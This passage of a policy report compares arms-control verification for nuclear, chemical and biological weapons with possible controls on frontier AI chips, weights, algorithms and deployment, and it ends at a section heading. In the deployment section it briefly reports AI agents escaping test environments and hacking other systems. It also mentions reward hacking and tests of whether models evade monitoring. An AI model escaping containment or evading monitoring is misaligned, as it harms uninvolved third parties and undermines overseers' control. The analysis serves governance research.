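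Inspectors also need to discover that material is missing before it can be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. It would need one to three months if it started from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Material that can be converted faster therefore requires more frequent checks.

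Material accounting can miss diversions. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator could also remove a little at a time, falsify the records, borrow material from another plant for an inspection or replace fuel with dummies. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore also uses cameras and seals.

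The IAEA's threshold partly reflects its budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the threshold as the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds.

Inspectors found a more serious gap after the 1991 Gulf War, when they uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. The accounts for declared plants can balance while a secret plant operates elsewhere, so the control point, though a good one, missed part of the activity. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it must report related work, such as making centrifuge parts, and give inspectors wider access and more ways to look for hidden activity. Vaynman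 and Volpe note that this access is still largely limited to nuclear sites and does not include spot checks of ordinary military bases.

The narrow use of nuclear technology helps explain why countries accepted such close inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would send inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in openness, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it knew West Germany had no bomb.

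Great-power interest explains other parts of the treaty better. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think they pressured weaker states to join. The treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA draws conclusions about those five only for selected facilities, under voluntary arrangements. A French enrichment plant is no harder to inspect than a German one, so this difference comes from politics. Politics also explains why the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The deal had some of the most intensive inspections ever devised, and the technology was no harder to monitor than it had been three years earlier.

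### Chemical weapons

Chemical plants are much harder to monitor than nuclear ones. There are thousands of them, many can switch from one product to another, and some weapon ingredients also go into ordinary goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, nevertheless bans the weapons completely and provides for inspections of private industry.

The convention sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, usually in smaller quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was a weapon in the First World War. The rules on production, reporting and inspection are strictest for Schedule 1.

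The Chemical Weapons Convention has a *general purpose criterion* as well as lists of chemicals, because a list can't include substances known only inside a secret laboratory. Under this criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that suits that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the convention's three lists, although Vaynman and Volpe place it in Schedule 3. A waterworks may store it to disinfect drinking water, but anyone who puts it into a bomb breaks the convention. The Montreal Protocol on ozone has no equivalent criterion, so its members can't control a gas until they have listed it.

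The criterion gives the ban complete coverage, but it helps less with verification. Inspectors can count drums of a listed chemical. With an unlisted one, they have to infer the owner's intent, and a suspicious quantity may be their only clue.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. No Novichok was on the convention's lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. In November 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first expansion of the lists since the treaty began. The change took effect in June 2020 and extended the rules on declaration and inspection to these substances. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with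 a related agent that was still not listed, which shows why the convention needs the criterion as well as the lists.

Commercial secrecy was a major issue in the negotiations. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the American chemical industry wanted to avoid intrusive inspections, but government officials persuaded it to accept them. Chemical companies were already used to visits from safety and environmental regulators. By the 1990s their technology was also mature and widely known, so a competitor would have learned little from a visit. Industry then helped write procedures that protected its remaining secrets. Under a rule called *managed access*, a company or military base must admit inspectors but may cover sensitive equipment and lock away unrelated data.

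Technology can explain the form of these inspections but not their timing. Talks began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections only in 1987, the year of the missile treaty. Chemical plants had not become easier to inspect in those seven years, but the Soviet leadership had changed, and the armed forces had found few uses for chemical weapons. Political reluctance also persists after ratification. A member that suspects another can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection", but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

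### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The drafters left out verification because it would have required on-site inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States agreed to the omission partly because it had already decided to end its own programme, saw little military value in the weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union had few reasons to cheat. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of the treaty.

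Tracking quantities of material, as nuclear inspectors do, would not work for biological weapons. A stock of plutonium stays the same size, but a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to look closely at what scientists do, at far more sites than there are nuclear plants.

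In the 1990s the members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without making violations much easier to detect. This is almost exactly the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe.

Commercial secrecy clearly mattered, since biotechnology companies opposed inspections more strongly than chemical companies had. But both technologies had wide civilian use, so integration doesn't explain the difference. Biotechnology was younger, and a single discovery could be worth a fortune to a competitor. The value of an industry's secrets seems to matter as much as how widely people use its technology.

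Politics also mattered, because many other governments were willing to continue with the draft in 2001 despite the same difficulties with fermenters and inspection. The United States had more to lose from visits because it had an especially large biotechnology industry and more defence research to protect, and it was powerful enough to end the talks. The technology made verification expensive and unreliable, but a government still had to judge those drawbacks unacceptable.

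The members returned to the question in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports only modest progress at the February 2026 session. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally. The diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned them that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The United Nations has scheduled the tenth session, the last before the group's mandate expires, for 7 to 11 December 2026.

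Even a successful session would not create inspections. The draft would set up one body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions in August about the words "legally-binding", while Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions.

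The most difficult remaining issue has been trade. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse. Delegates also argued about who may donate to a trust fund. Much of the remaining disagreement thus has little to do with telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. This supports the political explanation, although it may also be because the hardest technical questions are not yet being negotiated. The chair pointed out that these questions are becoming more urgent when he opened the August session, citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not found in nature.

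Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious candidate, because investigations of alleged attacks would fall within its remit. Vaynman and Volpe give similar advice for technologies in the dead zone, recommending limits on what states do with them instead of what they possess. An attack is easier to observe than a research programme, and investigating an attack reveals fewer commercial secrets, but investigators can start only after someone has used the weapon.

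## How controllable chips, model weights, algorithms and deployment are

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into their dead zone, but they treat AI as one technology and leave out components such as semiconductors. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, could have a narrower target, such as the chips that train and run models. It could also restrict *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. Other possible targets are training algorithms and *deployment*, the use of a finished model. The four questions about a control point have very different answers for each of these targets.

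### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Chips are the part of AI most like the chemicals that the ozone treaty controls. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and running the finished models for customers takes many more. Nearly all the risk from large models therefore depends on chips at some stage.

The supply of advanced AI chips is also very concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that can influence a few companies can influence the whole supply, much as the ozone treaty's members could by regulating a few chemical producers.

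Outsiders can see where many of the chips are. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and researchers find them in satellite images and building permits. But a satellite image can't show what the chips are calculating, and the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors are in a similar position to the port officials who could check a tanker's ballast tanks but couldn't watch its crew at sea.

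The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smuggling has weakened this control. A chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody outside the smuggling trade can count the chips.

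Smuggling should weaken a rule about who may operate a very large data centre less than a rule about who may own a chip. A few chips are easy to hide, but a hundred thousand running in one place need a power supply and cooling that are hard to conceal. This holds only if the country where the data centre stands has accepted the rule.

### Renting chips in another country

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and get the results over the internet, so no controlled object crosses the Chinese border, whereas a government that operates uranium centrifuges abroad still has to bring the uranium home. For years, renting chips abroad was a legal or at least tolerated way around the American restrictions.

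In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, issued an interim final rule intended to bring its controls on remote access to chips into line with those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too.

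"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small number compared with a frontier data centre.

The rule also anticipates several ways around it:

- An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings if it has linked them to share work.
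- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers later needs a licence at that point, even if someone else originally bought the chips.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences because of the risk that dealers will pass them on, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the agency's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

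The rule still applies to a physical object, but whether an exporter needs a licence now depends on who is using the chip. This makes the rule harder to enforce, because officials have to watch every operator of a large data centre instead of a few manufacturers, and find out who controls each operator's customers. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary that hides its ownership, or rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators, although training one model across separate sites is slow and awkward.

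The rule's effect will depend largely on how officials interpret "knows". American export law counts deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the rule by not asking who the customers are. But a seller who asks and is told a convincing lie has not broken the rule. The rule also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves, which are a form of leakage.

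The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to say whether it works, but its existence shows that controlling shipments was not enough.

### Weights and the cost of a copy

Model weights are numbers produced using those chips, but controlling them is a very different problem. Amazon's Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, has about 1.1 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up about 1.1 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

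The number of actors who hold a model's weights depends on whether the company has published them. Before publication, only the company and perhaps its cloud provider have them. Afterwards, anyone might have a copy, and no government can recall them. Countries with genetic resources face the same difficulty once a laboratory has uploaded a DNA sequence.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, and customers use these *closed* models through the companies' servers. Other developers publish the weights of their models, which are called *open-weight*. Closed weights can keep a capability scarce only until open-weight models catch up, and several groups have measured how quickly they do.

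Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open-weight models lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete.

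The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking, one of the abilities that most worries governments. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) examines GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it was about as good as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only as good as one from November 2025 on longer attacks.

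| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

If these figures hold, a company that guards its weights perfectly keeps the model's abilities from becoming widely available for three to seven months after release. That may be enough time to repair the software flaws the model can find, but it is very short compared with the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The gap may also be shrinking, since AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models.

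However, the comparisons start from the public release of a closed model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The time between a model first having an ability and anyone being able to download a model with that ability may therefore be longer than the table shows.

The lag also depends on choices about publication. Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, so a rule against publishing the most dangerous models would apply to few actors, and breaking it would be obvious to everyone. Publication is therefore a good control point, provided the rule is in place before the weights are released. Governments have so far been reluctant to use it. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk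 exclude open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

People can get around a control on weights even if the weights are never published. Someone can steal them, or a rival can train its own model on the closed model's answers. The second method, called *distillation*, captures part of the model's ability without a copy of the weights.

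### Export controls on software

Governments have twice tried to control software of this kind with rules designed for goods. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 countries in 2013, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and require export licences for them under national law. In December 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", mainly because European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

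The entry defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run in an unintended way. Members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself because the owner of every infected phone would otherwise have needed a licence to take it across a border.

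Security researchers objected that their work fitted this description. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to show how an attacker could use it, and sending that demonstration abroad might have required a licence. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The United States did not issue its rule until October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

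The main problem was distinguishing attack tools from test tools, because the difference often lies in who is using them. But the entry had some use. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan. The company was a suitable target because it had an address, employees and contracts. Software controls can evidently restrict a firm that sells a product openly, but they do little to stop someone from emailing a file or posting it online.

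The second attempt concerned model weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open weights were exempt. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. According to Morrison Foerster, the control on weights remained in the regulations until the remote-access rule formally removed it in November 2026.

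Nobody can judge how well this control would have worked, because protests by industry and allied governments, mostly about the chips, ended it before it operated. But its design had two weaknesses. Requiring a licence for a closed model achieves much less once an equally good open model appears, which now takes a few months. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also turned out to exclude many of the models it was supposed to cover.

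### The shrinking training run

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has been attractive to regulators because developers know it in advance and it used to track a model's ability fairly well. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that covers only training runs above that number would miss them. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in ability over the past few years, according to the Chinese technology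 outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also thinks that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

An estimate of the rate of progress shows what this means for a fixed threshold. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, the number needed for an equally good model after *t* years is

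C = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But at that rate efficiency improves tenfold in about 15 months, so equally capable models would soon fall below the lower threshold too.

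The calculation also matters for chips. Suppose a company rents 760 H100s, about the limit in the remote-access rule, and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed. Each chip then performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on about 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |

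Within a little over two years, a cluster that is harmless today could therefore reproduce today's frontier models without any extra chips. To keep the same coverage, a regime would have to lower its chip limit every year, and each reduction would bring in more data centres unrelated to frontier AI.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for small clusters. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help small training runs little and large ones much more. In an example with invented numbers, the same technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A sixfold gain measured at the frontier may therefore be smaller for someone with a few hundred chips.

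The amount of computing the strongest models need is also uncertain, because Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the top models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ and that the latest methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. How bad the news is depends on how much compute it takes to produce dangerous abilities. In any case, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would close a gap of this size within about eight months.

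Kaplan nevertheless called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use enormous amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for the later stages of training. Discovering a new method may therefore require a huge data centre, even if copying it does not. This makes the disclosure much stronger evidence against limits on a single training run than against limits on a company's total stock of chips.

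### Can anyone control an algorithm?

Algorithms are the worst of the four control points, although a regime would ideally act on them directly if they account for so much of the progress. An important improvement may fit into a few pages of text or in an engineer's memory, and engineers change jobs. Other researchers can also find the same idea independently. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a discovery.

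Outsiders can hardly observe algorithms, because developers have strong reasons to hide them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers advance faster.

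This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, with a commercial rival in place of a military one. It may be worse for algorithms than for missiles, because an inspector who understands a training method has already acquired it, which isn't true of an inspector who sees a missile.

A regime could instead measure the results of better algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. Unlike a count of operations, the loss falls when algorithms improve.

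Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. One reason is that loss does not measure what a model later learns through *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer rewards it for good answers. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on an index of ability, according to 机器之心, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

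Developers could also make the pretraining loss look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining. This wouldn't harm the finished product, and customers don't care about the loss. By contrast, to look worse on a test of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan also worries that limiting pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

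Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research. This combination should be harder to get around than any one number. But it gives up the main advantage of counting operations or chips, which is that an outsider can check the count without knowing much about the model. Companies measure loss on different data, so even the published figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are not comparable. Such a regime would need people inside each laboratory, and METR's experience shows how much of what they learn may remain secret.

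### Deployment

Regulators usually act when a product goes on sale, and this works quite well for closed models. Customers send their requests to the provider's servers, so a few companies can see how their models are used, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Governments need to supervise only those companies, much as they influenced millions of drivers by regulating carmakers.

Open-weight models have no central point of control. Anyone with enough chips can run one on their own premises, remove its safeguards and leave no record with the developer. This can be useful. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI breached its systems. But it also means that a regulator would have to oversee an unknown number of users and sites instead of a few providers.

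A model's ability at release also depends on how people use it. They can let it reason for longer, give it tools or run many copies. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of finding a working attack on a program, and the user can check automatically whether the attack works. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A safety test that allowed only one attempt would be very misleading. Such choices affect even Anthropic's published comparison, which tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

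The more serious gap is that harm can begin before deployment, because companies already use their strongest models internally. According to 机器之心, the best model that Anthropic was using internally in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A rule that applies only when customers get access would not cover the internal model.

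In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The victims had not bought anything or agreed to take part in a test. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying only on the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

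The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

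The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent reached other people's computers. The companies could reply that they had planned a closed test and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was. Either way, the lawmakers evidently assumed that a model under development could do little harm outside the laboratory, which was reasonable for most software.

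Governments could move the control point earlier, for example to when a company first gives a new model internet access or uses it in its own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested waiting some days before using a new internal model for AI research, so that evaluators can examine it first. A rule at this stage would apply to few companies and would cover internal use as well as sales. But outsiders cannot see when a company takes these steps, so the rule would depend on evaluators inside the company or on the company's word.

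### The four channels compared

The answers below are judgements about the technology as of December 2026, and several depend on each other. For instance, better algorithms reduce the coverage of any limit on chips, and publishing a model's weights removes the main control point for its deployment.

| Channel | How much of the harm does it cover? | How few actors hold it? | How readily can others observe it? | Are there ways around it? |
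|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nearly all from large models, but a fixed limit covers less each year | Very few makers, many data centres and renters | Large data centres are easy to see, their use is not | Smuggling, hidden renters, chips from countries outside the regime |
| Weights | Much of it for closed models, until open ones catch up in roughly 3 to 7 months | Very few before publication, unlimited afterwards | Publication is obvious, private copying is not | Theft, distillation, publication in another country |
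| Algorithms | A large and probably growing share | Few laboratories at first, then anyone who learns or rediscovers the method | Hardly at all, and inspection can give the method away | Publication, staff who change jobs, independent discovery |
| Deployment | Misuse by customers, but not harm from testing or internal use | Few providers of closed models, countless users of open ones | Well on a provider's own servers, poorly elsewhere | Private copies of open models, extra computing at the time of use |

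## Whether treaties for physical materials could host AI rules

No treaty on physical materials has been used to govern AI, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work. The evidence comes from comparisons with existing treaties and from design studies, in which researchers work out how a regime might operate. Such studies can show which parts of AI development a treaty would cover, but not whether governments would accept it or whether it would withstand determined cheating.

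The most detailed proposals would create a new body for AI that borrows the methods of the nuclear or chemical treaties, rather than hand AI to an existing body. One reason is that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is about atomic energy, so its members would have to grant it new powers before its inspectors could count chips.

### What the existing instruments would reach

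| Instrument | Existing host | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | IAEA | Chips in declared data centres and the work they do | Hidden data centres, copied weights, algorithms |
| Lists with a general purpose criterion | Chemical weapons body | In law, any model, method or use with a forbidden purpose | In practice, whatever leaves no trace for an inspector |
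| Production caps | Ozone treaty | New chips | Chips already installed, copied weights, algorithms, deployment |
| Trade licences | Export-control groups | Chips and chipmaking machines that cross a border | Home-made chips, rented computing, downloads, algorithms |

If inspectors applied nuclear material accounting to AI, the natural unit would be the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour). A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its declared work accounts for 68.4 million, leaving 3.6 million (5 per cent) unexplained. If the chips are H100s running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the unexplained hours are enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who can only measure to within 5 per cent could therefore rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations that month, but not one of 10²⁴. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty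 at large plutonium plants.

A clause like the chemical weapons treaty's general purpose criterion could ban any model intended for building biological weapons, including models that nobody has trained yet. It would formally cover all four channels, but inspectors would have to infer the owner's intent, and model weights look the same whatever the intent is. The treaty's lists are easier to check but slow to change. Members added Novichok agents 20 months after the Salisbury attack, whereas open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in three to seven months.

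Production caps would suit advanced chips because few companies make them. But under the ozone treaty's formula for consumption, a country that rents 100,000 chips abroad would appear to consume nothing. A cap would also have to count computing power instead of chips, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. Trade licences for chips already exist, but they miss a lot when they apply only to shipments, as the American rule of November 2026 on remote access shows.

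### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed combining inspections with trade controls. A new international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check that countries apply them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The proposal is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards.

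In some respects, chips are a better control point than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. A registry of advanced chips could start with reports from just six firms. The controls would also not affect most of the electronics industry, since AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

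Chips also go out of date within a few years. A country can keep enriched uranium for decades, but one that lost access to new chips would soon fall behind. Chipmaking countries could therefore keep withholding new chips as a penalty, and customs officers could identify the chips.

Belfield answers three common objections to an "IAEA for AI". The first is that governments disagree about the danger, and Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence. The second is that the IAEA has failed, and Belfield replies that the agency is successful according to most assessments. The third is that AI is intangible. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for training, which needs huge amounts of equipment and electricity and which inspectors could monitor much as they monitor uranium enrichment.

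That last reply depends on training runs remaining huge. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest that algorithms are already improving significantly.

Membership is another weakness. Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of mutual suspicion and existing export controls. But the leading open-weight model is Chinese, so the agency would have no access to one of the main sources of frontier models. Denying chips to outsiders also encourages them to smuggle, build their own chips and develop methods that need less computing. Belfield concedes this but points out that existing export controls already have the same effect.

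The IAEA grew slowly, taking about 13 years after its founding in 1957 to agree on a model for inspections. Belfield takes this as a sign that an AI agency could also start small, but the comparison is not very reassuring because AI changes so much in a single year.

### Six ways to check a data centre

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worked out how inspectors could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose to count computing power because it is fairly specialised and physically large. Algorithms take up hardly any space. Electricity is easy to detect, but factories and homes use it too.

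To be confident that a country complies, inspectors would have to establish four things:

1. The country trained and ran its declared models in the way it says.
2. Those models satisfy the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will use whichever method inspectors check least well, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a secret one is easy to hide.

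Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff.

Having several sources raises the chance of exposing a violation. If, hypothetically, each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of exposing it and they were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. With three sources, it would be about 66 per cent. However, only the three that rely on people could start without much preparation, and they are probably not independent of each other, because employees who are loyal enough not to report a violation may also lie about it in an interview.

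The technical sources raise the problem of secrecy, because a company's weights and training code are very valuable to rivals. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster, secured by both sides, that would rerun part of the declared work and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". This resembles the sensor that inspectors used at the Soviet missile factory.

They conclude that governments could eventually become confident in such checks, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Even a successful check would show only that a country had followed the rule, and a model can comply with a limit on the number of operations and still be dangerous.

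*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related mechanisms. Governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records. Software can identify AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters inside the chips, are among the least developed.

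Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also restrict the cables so that, for example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections among themselves but only slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be enough for answering users' questions, but not for the groups to train a large model together efficiently.

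Inspectors could check the equipment in advance, as they can with the ballast tanks on oil tankers. But this advantage depends on AI training continuing to need fast connections, and several groups are working on methods that need much less bandwidth.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

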